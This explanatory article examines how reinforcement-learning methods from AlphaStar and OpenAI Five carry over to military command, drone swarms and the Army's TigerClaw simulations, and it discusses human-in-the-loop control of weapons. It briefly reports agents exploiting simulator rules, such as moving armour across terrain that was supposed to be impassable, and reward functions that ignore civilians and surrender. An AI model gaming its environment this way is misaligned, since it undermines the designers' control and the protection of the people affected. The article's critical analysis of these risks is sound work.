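# Military uses of AI that plays real-time strategy and MOBA games: unit control, drone swarms and human judgement in combat

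## What strategy games ask of a player and what armies want from a machine

Real-time strategy (RTS) games and multiplayer online battle arenas (MOBAs) are video games about armed conflict. In an RTS game, each player builds and commands many units at once, without taking turns. In a MOBA, two teams fight, and each player usually controls a single character. In 2019, two machine-learning systems reached the top level of human play: DeepMind's AlphaStar in StarCraft II, an RTS game, and OpenAI Five in Dota 2, a MOBA. Military laboratories took up the same methods, first for simulated battles and then for aircraft and drones.

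### A minute of each game

A StarCraft II player looks down on one part of the map through a movable camera, with a small overview of the whole map in a corner of the screen. In one minute partway through a match, workers might carry minerals and gas to the base while the player spends the income on another barracks and a few soldiers. The player also sends a scout toward the enemy's side, because players see only what their own units can see, and the "fog of war" hides the rest. The scout finds tanks, and moments later the player's army meets them at the foot of a ramp. The player pulls wounded soldiers to the rear, turns everyone else's fire on one tank at a time, and briefly moves the camera back to the base to order replacements.

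*World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) divides the player's work into two levels. One is the economy, which involves mining, building and developing better weapons. The other is unit control, which means deciding from moment to moment where each unit in a fight should move, whom it should attack and when it should withdraw. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) report in *StarCraft II*, the paper with which DeepMind opened the game to AI researchers, that people manage both with 30 to 300 actions a minute and that professionals often exceed 500 in bursts. At any instant the player has roughly 100 million possible actions to choose from. A poor choice of what to build may do no visible harm until the armies meet, thousands of steps later. The match ends when one side has lost all its buildings.

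In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a large structure in the other team's base, and a match usually lasts about 45 minutes. Each player controls one hero and can see whatever any teammate sees. Suppose a player is waiting beside a path where small computer-controlled soldiers march toward the enemy base, because striking the last blow on an enemy soldier earns gold. Two enemy heroes have disappeared from the overview map, and they may be circling through the forest to attack or may have gone to the far side. When a teammate in trouble asks for help, the player must decide within a second or two whether to go, and in the fight that follows must time a spell to work with a teammate's. A hero who dies returns at the base after a delay.

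The RTS player resembles a commander whose many units have no will of their own, while the MOBA team resembles a squad of five fighters with different skills who must coordinate. Writers do not always separate the two genres. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's account of its OpenAI Five system, calls the MOBA Dota 2 a real-time strategy game. But OpenAI removed the few items that let a player control several units at once, because they would have made the engineering harder. OpenAI Five's victories are therefore evidence about teamwork among five heroes, not about one commander's control of an army.

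### How a machine learns when to retreat

Both systems learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error: the system tries actions, collects a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. The formula that hands out the points is the reward function. The learned rule that turns what the system observes into an action is its policy. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, write the quantity that the system tries to maximise as a sum over time:

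R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A damaged tank facing an enemy tank can fight on or withdraw for repairs. In this invented example, the player gains 10 points for destroying the enemy tank and loses 10 if its own is destroyed. The damaged tank wins three fights in ten, so fighting on is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4 points on average. Withdrawing earns nothing immediately, but a repaired tank wins seven fights in ten, which is worth +4 on average. If the next fight comes 50 steps later and the discount factor γ is 0.99, that fight is worth 0.99⁵⁰ × 4, or about 2.4 points, so withdrawing is the better policy.

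The machine has to learn which choice is better from the results of its fights, because it isn't given these odds. A simple method called Q-learning starts with an estimate of 0 for each choice and, after every fight, moves the estimate for the choice made part of the way toward the result, say a tenth. One lost fight takes the estimate for fighting on from 0 to −1, and a win after that brings it up to 0.1. After thousands of fights that estimate hovers around −4 and the estimate for withdrawal settles higher, so the tank withdraws. StarCraft and Dota have far too many situations for a table of such estimates, so a neural network either produces the estimates or represents the policy directly.

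If the designer adds a penalty of 10 points for every retreat, withdrawal is worth about −7.6, and the same procedure produces a tank that stays and is usually destroyed. Any apparent courage or caution in the tank comes from a number that a person chose before training began. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar penalty on a StarCraft II map that the US Army Research Laboratory adapted to a military scenario. The agent gained 10 points for crossing a dry river bed and lost 10 for falling back over it. It also gained 10 for destroying an enemy unit and lost 10 for losing a friendly one. Goecks and colleagues concede that policies of this kind will sacrifice units for a higher final score, which a human commander might not accept, and that a penalty for losses is hard to balance against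 the other goals.

In self-play, a copy or an earlier version of the learner controls the enemy tank, so the opposition improves as the learner does. If the copies learn that damaged tanks are easy to chase down, withdrawing stops working, and the policy has to find something better, such as withdrawing toward friendly units. OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Developers usually keep older opponents because a policy can otherwise forget how to beat tactics that have gone out of use.

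Adding a second friendly tank makes this a problem of multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several learners cooperate, compete or do both. If the two tanks share a reward, one may learn to cover the other's retreat. Learning also becomes harder, because it is unclear from a shared reward which tank earned it, and each tank has a partner whose behaviour keeps changing. Most of the game systems that Li and colleagues reviewed handle this by giving the learners information about the whole battle during training, while during play each acts only on what it can observe itself. This approach is appealing for machines that may lose radio contact with one another.

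### What attracts soldiers, and what is missing

A chess player has about 35 legal moves at a time, takes turns and sees the whole board. In Dota 2, OpenAI Five chose among 8,000 to 80,000 actions at each step, against opponents who moved at the same time and whom it mostly could not see. A military headquarters also has to cope with hidden information, many moving parts, time pressure and an enemy who adapts. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, drew the comparison after OpenAI Five's early wins over strong amateur teams. It argued that a military planner usually has more information than a Dota player, but less freedom of action and a tiny fraction of the practice. It also guessed that some version of the system could "probably" plan operations better than the reader if it could read the information officers use to plan, though nobody had tested this.

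Goecks and colleagues have a more practical motive. They work on command and control, which means directing forces by gathering information, deciding, giving orders and following them up. They expect future battles to move too fast for a staff that does most of this by hand. Earlier planning software, some of it from the 1990s, worked well within a rigid description of the problem, but each new weapon or tactic required slow and expensive manual rework. A system that learns from simulated battles might avoid that rework. Reinforcement learning needs millions of steps of practice, which games can supply quickly because they run faster than real time.

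StarCraft leaves out much of war. A player wins by destroying every enemy building, all of which are legitimate targets, and there are no civilians to spare. A player can concede the match, but a soldier in the game cannot surrender, so the machine never has to recognise a person who has stopped fighting. A "legal" action in StarCraft is one that the software allows, whereas in war unlawful acts are physically possible and somebody has to choose not to commit them. Orders always reach the game's units, which feel no fear and obey at once, even when the order is suicidal. Producing units requires an economy, but a tank in the field does not run out of fuel or ammunition.

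The fog of war in these games hides the enemy, but apart from a few decoy spells, whatever a player sees is really there. In a real war, reports can be late, mistaken or dishonest. An article in The Cove pointed out that a machine cannot stand on a hill to check the map, or tell from a nervous officer's eyes that a report has been fudged.

A designer could add civilians and fuel to a simulation and attach penalties to them. This would help, but someone would have to decide how to weigh a civilian's death against a captured bridge, and the simulation would still be a guess about war. Learning systems are good at finding errors in such guesses. In early experiments, Goecks and colleagues found that their agent had moved armoured vehicles across terrain that was supposed to be impassable. They also cite a comparison by Walsh and colleagues of ten games with ten command tasks, which found the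 real tasks very different, mostly because games have fixed rules that AI agents regularly exploit. This seems a more serious objection than the fantasy units and laser guns, which an army can quickly replace using a map editor.

### Who decides on an attack

Skill at directing units is separate from permission to use force, and the terms for that permission are inconsistent. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon, in roughly these words, as one that selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the directive classifies weapons by the operator's role, not by how sophisticated the technology is. A crude weapon can therefore be fully autonomous, while an advanced StarCraft-like planner is not if it waits for a person to approve every shot.

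Three phrases describe the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, or at least choose the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody chooses the target, approves the attack or supervises the weapon. The Congressional Research Service uses the term "lethal autonomous weapon" only for machines with the human out of the loop. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), is wider and includes weapons under an operator's supervision. So two officials can agree on everything a weapon does and still disagree about whether it is "autonomous". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an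 Overhaul*, written in July 2026 as the Pentagon prepared to revise the directive, says that the term has no settled meaning and that people routinely conflate the categories.

These categories are harder to apply when one person controls many machines. A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so that one operator directs the group rather than each drone. Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* describes a field experiment by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one person directed 130 physical robots, and simulated drones flew in formation with the real ones. If each of the 130 robots needed one decision a minute, the operator would have less than half a second for each decision. An operator could approve every attack only if attacks were rare or approved in batches, and batch approval is a weaker check.

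The article in The Cove concludes from this that, because people are slow and fallible, the side that involves the fewest people in the fewest decisions will decide faster and better, and its opponents will have little choice but to do the same. Faster decisions are plausible, but the claim that they will be better needs evidence that the machine's judgement holds up outside its simulator. The same article identifies the possibility that it won't as the main risk of early adoption.

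### Three things that could pass from game to war

Of the ways game-playing AI might reach the battlefield, the least likely is direct use of a trained agent, such as the network that won at StarCraft or Dota. Such a network has no obvious use outside its own game. OpenAI Five takes in about 16,000 values that describe a Dota match and returns commands that have meaning only in Dota. Even within Dota, engineers had to modify the network to keep its skill when the game's publisher changed the rules or OpenAI changed its own code. Berner and colleagues count more than twenty of these modifications, which the engineers called surgery, in ten months.

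The training method is a far better candidate for military use. Reinforcement learning needs an environment, a set of actions and a reward function, and an army can supply its own versions of all three. The new policy is then trained from scratch, and only the method comes from the game. Performance outside the simulator is the evidence to look for, because a policy usually loses some of its skill when it moves to a physical machine, a loss that engineers call the sim-to-real gap.

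The interface of strategy games, in which one person directs many units from above, may also carry over, and it requires no machine learning. The operator of the 130 robots wore a virtual-reality headset and saw them laid out on a three-dimensional map, much as in a strategy game. At RISE, a Swedish research institute, Oscar Bjurling and colleagues studied three commercial games, one of which has swarms of up to 32,000 drones, and built a control interface for simulated wildfire and search-and-rescue missions. Three professors at George Mason University are working on how a single operator can manage a mixed swarm of air and ground vehicles for military planners, according to the university's *The new art of herding robots* (2026).

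The Pentagon wanted such an interface more than two years before OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions. Defense One's *Wanted by the Military* (2016) reported that its OFFSET programme, which later ran the experiment with 130 robots, was seeking a controller that would let a foot soldier steer "potentially hundreds" of unmanned machines in a city.

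## AlphaStar and OpenAI Five: how machines learned to control units and teams

When the Pentagon began looking for such a controller in 2016, no program could beat even a strong casual player at StarCraft. Most programs followed handwritten rules, and the best ones made up for weak strategy by issuing tens of thousands of commands a minute or viewing the whole map at once. In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 world champions, and that October DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the highest of StarCraft II's seven leagues.

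Game-playing AI has advanced since then. According to *Искусственный интеллект впервые обыграл человека в военную игру Stratego* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Российская газета, a system trained by self-play has beaten the world's best players of Stratego, a war board game in which the enemy's pieces stay hidden until they clash. In Huang and Xiao's *Compiled Agency* (2026), AI coding agents wrote programs from scratch to play StarCraft II, and one by GPT-6 Astra won all 16 test games against the strongest built-in opponent, which the game allows to cheat. The best human-written programs for the older StarCraft: Brood War are still ahead. In McPheeters's *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (2026), the programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote in an hour won only 7% of their games against three of them.

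### AlphaStar began by copying people

At every step AlphaStar chose what kind of action to take, which of its units should carry it out, where to aim it, and how long to wait before looking at the game again. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues put the number of combinations at about 10²⁶, far more than the 100 million in DeepMind's 2017 interface, partly because an order can go to any subset of the player's units. The main reward came only at the end of a match, after thousands of actions: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount for delay.

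Trial and error alone fails on a problem this large. Suppose a policy has learned to fight decently with ground troops. If it builds aircraft, it will use them badly and lose more often, so training pushes it back to ground troops before it has learned to use aircraft well. The probability of finding the right sequence of several thousand actions by chance, from building the first air base to carrying out a competent air attack, is practically nil.

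DeepMind therefore started with imitation. It gave the network the state of a recorded game, had it predict what the human player did next, and adjusted its parameters to make the predictions more accurate. The first round used 971,000 games by players in the top 22%, and a second, shorter round used 16,000 games won by very highly rated players. With imitation alone, AlphaStar played better than 84% of ranked players.

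Human play continued to guide AlphaStar during reinforcement learning. Training penalized the network for departing from the human-like policy and, in some games, rewarded it for following an opening taken from a human game. Vinyals and colleagues tested the effect of this guidance in a smaller experiment, using one map and one of StarCraft's three races, or armies. They rated each version on a scale where a player that never acts scores 0. The version with all the human data scored 1,540, while the version with none scored 149, below the 418 of the game's own Very Easy opponent.

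An army would find this step hard to copy. Vinyals and colleagues say that imitation works only where many demonstrations exist, and nobody has a million recorded battles with every order and position. Exercises and simulator sessions might fill part of the gap, but they record how officers behave in training rather than in combat.

### Why the league needed players that were not trying to win everything

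The next stage was self-play, which can cycle through strategies without improving. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), gives the example of rock-paper-scissors. A player who favours rock loses to a copy that has switched to paper, which loses to a copy that has switched to scissors, which loses to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but after three switches the player is back where it started. StarCraft is similar because each type of unit beats some types and loses to others.

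Playing against all earlier versions, the usual remedy, wastes a great many games on opponents that the learner beats every time. AlphaStar's training therefore favoured the difficult ones. A learner A met an old version B with a probability proportional to

(1 − P(A beats B))ᵖ

where p controls how strongly the choice leans toward hard opponents. Take p = 2 and, as an invented example, three old versions that A beats in 95%, 60% and 20% of games. Their weights are 0.0025, 0.16 and 0.64, so A spends about 80% of its games on the version that usually beats it, 20% on the middle one, and almost none on the one it has already mastered.

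DeepMind's other remedy was to add players with a different aim. Someone who wants to improve at StarCraft may ask a friend to practise one particular attack against them, over and over. The friend is not trying to become a good all-round player, only to show up a weakness. AlphaStar's league had twelve learners, most of which did this kind of work:

- Three main agents, one for each race, trained to beat everyone.
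- Three main exploiters trained only against the main agents. When an exploiter was winning more than 70% of its games against all three, a frozen copy of it joined the league as a permanent opponent. The exploiter then went back to the network that imitated humans and started looking for another weakness.
- Six league exploiters trained against the whole league, to find strategies that no player in it could answer.

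A main agent played 35% of its games in ordinary self-play and 50% against old versions chosen by difficulty. The other 15% were against past exploiters and opponents it could no longer beat. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, the DeepMind researcher Oriol Vinyals said AlphaStar had learned to use a single unit to plug the gap that players often deliberately leave in the wall of buildings protecting their base. He attributed this especially to the exploiters, because one of them would probably have slipped through an imperfect wall.

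The smaller experiment supports this account. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The full league grew to almost 900 frozen players over 44 days of training. In it, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million trios that included at least one exploiter and in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. They found about 200 such trios among the main agents alone. So the main agents had mostly escaped this circular pattern, at least for the strategies that the exploiters discovered.

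Each of the twelve learners played 16,000 matches at once on specialised hardware, but the finished agent ran on a single high-end consumer graphics card. This is attractive to a military buyer because the training hardware can stay in a data centre. However, the agent in the field has only the strategies that the league found beforehand.

### A faster agent played worse

In December 2018, a preliminary AlphaStar won all ten games against two professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz and Dario "TLO" Wünsch. It played a single race on a single map, under looser limits on its actions, and did not have to move a camera. Wünsch was not playing his usual race. DeepMind then tried an early version that had to use a camera, and Komincz beat it.

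The team worked out stricter conditions with Wünsch for the 2019 tests. AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions, including camera movements, in any five seconds. It received full details of enemy units only where the camera was pointing. About a tenth of a second passed between an observation and the resulting action. The network also set the delay before its next observation in advance, averaging 0.37 seconds but sometimes lasting several seconds, so it could react late to a surprise. Its peak action rate was well below that of human players, although Rock Paper Shotgun notes that people waste many of their actions by repeating the same command. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) reports that Elon Musk promised similar human-like limits for a match he wants to hold between his company's Grok 5 model and a top team in League of Legends, another MOBA.

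Vinyals and colleagues trained agents under several limits on how fast they could act. Tight limits hurt performance, but so did limits looser than AlphaStar's. They suspect that agents able to act faster focus on perfecting small fights and learn fewer strategies. Wünsch had noticed a similar pattern. He told Rock Paper Shotgun that before the restrictions, AlphaStar often favoured one type of unit and ended the game with a single perfect attack, and that its play became more varied soon after the limits were introduced.

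The comparison was between agents with the same amount of training on one map, and a longer run might have changed the order, so it does not show that speed is a handicap in a fight. But it weakens the case for expecting an army's advantage to come from reaction speed, because the quickest way for an agent to win in the simulator may be a trick that keeps it from learning the rest of the game.

Under the stricter conditions, AlphaStar played anonymously on the public European server against people who had agreed to take part. Its final ratings with the three races were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, which put it above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked players. The same calculation gave Wünsch a higher rating of 6,334, and Komincz said that as a professional he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

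Vinyals and colleagues state that their tests also did not directly measure whether players could exploit AlphaStar by facing it repeatedly, a question that would matter a great deal in war. Opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar, so they could not study it. DeepMind stopped an earlier round when the accounts lost their anonymity after 50 games. The final agents played only 30 games with each race. They played on just four maps because the server had changed its selection a few weeks earlier and the team chose to use the maps that remained instead of retraining.

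### OpenAI Five: five copies of one player

To get five heroes to fight as a team, OpenAI used five copies of one neural network, each controlling one hero. The copies had the same 159 million parameters but separate memories, and an extra input identified the hero each one controlled. Dota teammates share their vision, so the copies received almost the same data, except for a few items such as the distance from their own hero to each other unit. Before each decision, the system lined up part of the processed data from all five copies and kept the highest value in each position, so something in one copy's data could affect the other four.

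The copies acted 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game. Their reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds, slightly faster than the 250 milliseconds typical of people reacting to something they see.

Unlike AlphaStar, OpenAI Five did not imitate human games. It started from random play and learned by self-play against the mix of current and older versions described earlier, without exploiters. Engineers guided it with a detailed reward function, which they wrote at the start from their own knowledge of Dota and changed little afterwards. Winning earned every hero on the team 5 points, and destroying one of the enemy's barracks earned them 6. A hero who died lost 1 point.

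The system adjusted those figures, which on their own would make a barracks matter more than the match. It subtracted the enemy team's average reward, so that a gain for one side was always a loss for the other. It also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes played, because heroes become so powerful late in a game that the last stretch would otherwise dominate the learning. After half an hour the factor is 0.6³, or about 0.22, and a barracks is worth only 1.3 points.

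A further adjustment made the five heroes into a team. If ρᵢ is what hero i earned and ρ̄ is the average over all five, the hero's final reward was

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

OpenAI called τ "team spirit". Suppose a hero loses 1 point by dying to hold off the enemy, while a teammate uses the time to collect gold worth 2 points and the others earn nothing. At τ = 0, the dead hero's copy gets −1 and learns to avoid such situations. At τ = 1, all five get (2 − 1)/5 = 0.2, so dying for the team is rewarded. OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training. A low value helps at the beginning because it gives each hero a clear signal about its own fighting, while a high value matches the designers' goal of having the team win. An army might want cheap drones to sacrifice themselves in the same way.

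The agent also had to take into account rewards far enough into the future. Berner and colleagues define a policy's horizon as the length of a step divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. Steps of 0.133 seconds and γ = 0.9993 give a horizon of about three minutes. When they continued training a skilled agent with longer horizons, up to 6 to 12 minutes, it won more often.

OpenAI's agents needed extra help to learn some skills. Roshan is a powerful monster that stays in one place on the Dota map and gives valuable items to the team that kills it. The early agents died whenever they approached it, so they learned to stay away and never discovered that they had later become strong enough to win. OpenAI solved this by giving Roshan a random amount of health in each training game, which sometimes made it very easy to kill. AlphaStar had the same difficulty with aircraft, and in both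 cases people who knew the game had to find a workaround.

### What the Dota victories establish

OpenAI Five lost both of its games at Dota's world championship in August 2018. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning champions, 2–0. A few days later OpenAI opened the system to the public for four days, partly to find out whether unusual play could beat it consistently. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them.

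That percentage includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, some before the fighting had started. OpenAI counted these as wins. Without them, the record is 4,075 wins and 42 defeats, or 99.0%, so they do little to inflate the figure. Twenty-nine teams inflicted the 42 defeats, so at least some teams won more than once. They may have found a weakness, but luck and skill could also explain the repeat wins, and four days is a short time to study an opponent. Still, this was a harder test than AlphaStar's, because the players knew what they were playing against.

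OpenAI Five played a narrower game than ordinary Dota. Only 17 of the 117 heroes were available, the items for controlling several units were missing, and hand-written rules determined which items to buy and which abilities to improve. In a small experiment, training with 80 heroes slowed early progress by only about 20%, so limits on time and money may explain the short list of heroes. The experiment did not go far enough to show whether an agent trained with 80 heroes would also have beaten the champions.

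OpenAI repeatedly performed "surgery" on the network to add new inputs and actions. To add new data to the input x of a layer that computes y = Wx, the engineers extended the table of weights W with zeros. The new data then had no effect, and the agent played exactly as before until further training changed the zeros. New actions required more care. When the engineers gave the network control of "buyback", in which a dead hero pays gold to return at once, it used the option so badly that its whole strategy deteriorated. They went back and introduced buyback in a small share of training games, then gradually increased that share.

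Berner and colleagues estimate that without surgery, starting again after each major change, training would have taken 40 months instead of 10. Surgery also let OpenAI move to a new version of Dota eight days before the match with OG. Afterwards, OpenAI trained a fresh network for two months in the final version of the game. It used about a fifth of the computing power, yet it beat the patched agent in more than 98% of games.

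### Scharre's inference from games to war

Neither team built its system for military use, and Vinyals and colleagues mention personal assistants, self-driving cars and robotics as possible uses. The best-known argument that these systems matter for war comes from Paul Scharre, director of studies at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. He makes it in *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (2023), an article adapted from his book *Four Battlegrounds*. Scharre reasons that the machine has the same information, resources and units in these games as the human player, so if it wins, it must be better at processing information, making decisions and acting on them, which are the tasks of command and control. He concludes that machines "can dramatically outperform humans in command and control" and that an army which trained algorithms for these tasks might leave its rivals helpless.

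Scharre says that the particular algorithms and tactics from these games would not work in real combat, but he expects more general abilities to carry over: speed, precision, attention to the whole map, coordination, and calm judgement about which risks to take. OpenAI Five's play gives some support for the last of these. Human players tend to pull back when a hero is badly hurt, whereas OpenAI Five seemed to judge very precisely when attacking with a wounded hero was worth the risk.

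The evidence is weaker for command of an army than for teamwork. AlphaStar directed large numbers of units and played extremely well, but it did not surpass the best professionals once it had to use a camera and keep to a limit on actions. OpenAI Five, which did beat world champions, directed five heroes. Scharre writes that AI agents are better at unit tactics even at human speed, but Wünsch thought AlphaStar controlled some units better than people do and others worse, and he had seen it blow up its own troops with an area attack. Scharre also claims that an agent can take in the whole StarCraft map at once. This fits the preliminary AlphaStar better than the version that reached Grandmaster, which saw enemy units in full only inside its camera view.

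Scharre points out that nobody in war would hold a machine to 22 actions in five seconds, so the limits may understate what such a system could do. This is a fair point about reflexes but a weaker one about planning, where the unrestricted agents were less varied. Scharre also thinks that agents in both games relied on small-unit tactics, perhaps at the expense of long-term plans.

Scharre also acknowledges that OpenAI Five was brittle. At a demonstration in 2018, OpenAI let the audience choose the machine's heroes. The audience picked a bad team, and OpenAI Five stuck to its usual tactics and lost. Scharre adds that every update to Dota forced the researchers to perform surgery on the model, which would otherwise often struggle with even modest changes. His claim about updates needs some qualification, because most of the surgeries that Berner and colleagues list came from OpenAI's own additions,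 such as new data or new actions. They list only three that accompanied a new version of Dota, and they found that the old policy usually coped well enough with a new version to adapt smoothly as training continued.

That last condition makes the comparison with war difficult. When the publisher of Dota changed the game, OpenAI received the new version and could run it on thousands of machines. An army facing a new jammer or a new kind of drone would not be given a simulator of it. It would have to notice the change, work out how the new weapon behaves, build it into its own simulation and retrain, all while the old policy was still in the field. Doing this quickly could be a real military advantage, but it would depend on intelligence officers and engineers at least as much as on the agent.

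Newer work suggests that preparing against a weak opponent is poor preparation for a strong one. Huang and Xiao tested finished StarCraft II programs at difficulty levels other than the ones they were developed against. Programs that GPT-6 Astra had developed against the Elite opponent won at most one game in six against the harder Insane opponent. Its best program developed against the hardest level won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels. These programs are ordinary code, so the result may not apply to neural networks like AlphaStar, but it is a reason for concern when a commander's simulated enemy is less capable than the real one.

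The coordination that impressed OpenAI Five's opponents depended on its five agents running the same network on nearly the same data, which was complete and up to date at every step. Scharre describes the agents as separate team members under the control of different AI players, but they were separate only in a technical sense. Drones under radio jamming may each have only their own camera and an old message from a neighbour. An agent trained like OpenAI Five would have had no practice in that situation, and researchers have had to train machines specifically to cooperate from partial, local views.

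Giving units the same information is not enough to make them coordinate. In *JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a fast model chose StarCraft II actions while GPT-6 Astra supplied plans. The combination won both full games it played against the strongest built-in opponent that does not cheat. In 105 small battles, where every unit drew on the same description of its side and the visible enemies, it won 7 and lost 98. The units chose their actions independently, so several could fire on a target that one could have destroyed. Neither model was trained specifically for the game, whereas AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were trained extensively on theirs. The result is therefore little evidence against reinforcement learning, but it suggests that a good strategist with a clear view of the battle will not automatically be good at unit control.

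Although his conclusion about command and control is bolder, Scharre recommends only that the US military invest in prototypes, experiments and wargames to learn where such systems are useful. Berner and colleagues guess that their methods should work in any continuous, zero-sum contest between two sides that can run in hundreds of thousands of parallel simulations. That guess could help the military choose its experiments. A duel between two aircraft nearly fits the description, but a campaign in a populated city fits it much less well because it involves allies, civilians and an enemy who may prefer to negotiate. The American and Chinese armies' first experiments with artificial commanders used a simulated ground battle, which falls somewhere in between.

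## TigerClaw and ReLeGs: two armies train an artificial commander

The US Army Research Laboratory trained a neural network to direct ground troops in a simulated combat scenario called TigerClaw. The German Army, working with the aerospace company Airbus, trained another in a project called ReLeGs, short for "reinforcement learning for complex combat situations". Both groups published results in 2021. They took only the training method from the games and supplied their own troops, terrain and scoring.

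### A brigade attack inside StarCraft II

TigerClaw began as an exercise for Army captains at Fort Benning, Georgia. In the scenario, a task force with Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles must cross a dry river bed, the Thar Thar Wadi, destroy an enemy force with T-90 tanks, and seize an objective named Lion (Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues, 2021, *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)*).

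The laboratory rebuilt this battle in StarCraft II's map editor. It made a desert map with an impassable wadi and a few crossing points, with distances scaled to match the real area. It also altered the game's units and replaced their pictures with standard military map symbols.

| Military unit | StarCraft II unit under the symbol |
|---|---|
| Armour | Siege Tank, in tank mode |
| Artillery | Siege Tank, in siege mode |
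| Mechanised infantry | Hellion, a fast car with a flamethrower |
| Infantry | Marine |
| Mortar | Marauder, a heavily armoured foot soldier |
| Anti-armour | Reaper, a soldier with a jetpack |
| Aviation | Banshee, an attack aircraft |

The laboratory took weapon ranges from public sources and speeds from the exercise's written orders. It had to estimate how much damage each unit could inflict and survive, and it chose values that would give both sides a hard fight. Most units had a single weapon, although a real company carries several kinds. The casualty figures from this version are therefore weak evidence of what would happen at a real wadi.

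In the altered game, friendly units defended themselves only if the player or the agent ordered them to. The enemy either followed a script or attacked all-out under the control of one of the game's built-in opponents. The agent received 20 small images of the battlefield and 13 other values, such as the resources available. It then chose an action and a point on the screen to aim it at.

StarCraft normally scores players by the value of their units and buildings. The laboratory replaced this with the reward described earlier, which adds 10 points for each enemy platoon destroyed and each crossing of the wadi, and subtracts 10 for each platoon lost. These equal weights amount to a policy on casualties, because the score doesn't change when the side loses one platoon to destroy an enemy platoon or to get another of its own across.

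Twenty copies of the agent trained in parallel, fighting 8,000 battles against a built-in opponent. The laboratory then ran 100 test battles and compared the agent's results with those of a player that acted at random and a human who played 10 battles. The agent had a slightly higher average score than the human and lost fewer troops.

The comparison with people rests on ten games by one player, which can't establish how well officers would do, and the agent had practised this one battle thousands of times. It also trained against a fixed opponent, whereas AlphaStar trained against a league of AI players that looked for its weaknesses. Goecks and colleagues write in their summary that the trained agents "significantly outperform" human and doctrine-based commanders, but the evidence fits the description in their results section, where they call the StarCraft agent's performance comparable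 to the human's and slightly better.

### The same attack in a military simulator

The laboratory's second experiment addresses part of this criticism by moving TigerClaw out of the game and into OpSim, a simulator that plugs into the Army's command software. OpSim was built to help staffs compare plans. It tracks fuel and ammunition, which StarCraft does not, and gives each unit only the information its own sensors can detect.

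The agent was also compared with a stronger baseline, a rule-based commander that military experts had written for OpSim to follow Army doctrine. The learned commander trained for 44 hours on 212,000 simulated battles, and then both commanders fought the same scenario. Over 100 test battles, friendly losses averaged about 4 units under the rule-based commander and 0.4 under the learned one, while enemy losses rose from 5.4 to 8.4. An earlier version, which Narayanan and colleagues trained on 175,000 battles, had already cut friendly losses to 0.5, so the result didn't depend on one lucky training run.

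The learned commander won by sending only its companies of Abrams and Bradleys into the fight and keeping its vulnerable units away from the enemy. An officer would find this sensible. Whether it would work outside OpSim depends on how accurately the simulator represents the threats that tanks usually need help against, such as hidden infantry with anti-tank missiles. It also isn't clear how much of the gain came from good command and how much from the rule-based commander being poor at this scenario. A comparison with several officers using OpSim would have been more informative.

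OpSim's reward function gave 1 point for destroying an enemy unit and took away 1 for losing a friendly unit. Damage counted for half as much. Each step also took away 0.01 points for every kilometre between a unit and the goal. For a unit ten kilometres away, ten steps of delay therefore took away 1 point, the same as losing a friendly unit. The agent would learn from this exchange rate even if nobody believed that ten steps of delay were as bad as losing a unit and its crew.

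To see what the casualty results are worth under these weights, ignore damage and distance and let E be the number of enemy units destroyed and F the number of friendly units lost:

S = E − F

The rule-based commander scores 5.4 − 4.0 = 1.4, and the learned commander scores 8.4 − 0.4 = 8.0. In training, the friendly side's full reward averaged 195 when the laboratory stopped to test it, so most of that reward came from something other than a single count of destroyed units. The simple formula still shows which outcomes mattered and which did not.

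### Nobody in the simulation can surrender

Suppose that the learned commander's artillery also kills three civilians in a farmhouse in every battle, and that the tanks destroy an enemy unit after it raises a white flag. The score is still 8.0, because civilian deaths don't affect it and destroying a surrendering unit earns the same point as destroying any other. The same events would leave the rule-based commander's score at 1.4. Accepting the surrender would have lowered the learned commander's score by a point, because the enemy unit would have survived.

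A designer might add a penalty w for each of C civilian deaths:

S = E − F − wC

If only the learned commander kills the three civilians, its score is 8.0 − 3w. With w = 1 it gets 5.0 and still beats the rule-based commander easily. It falls behind only when w exceeds 2.2, that is, when a civilian's death counts more than twice as much as the loss of a friendly unit. The designer has to choose w before training, and a human commander who finds it too low can't correct it by giving the trained agent an order.

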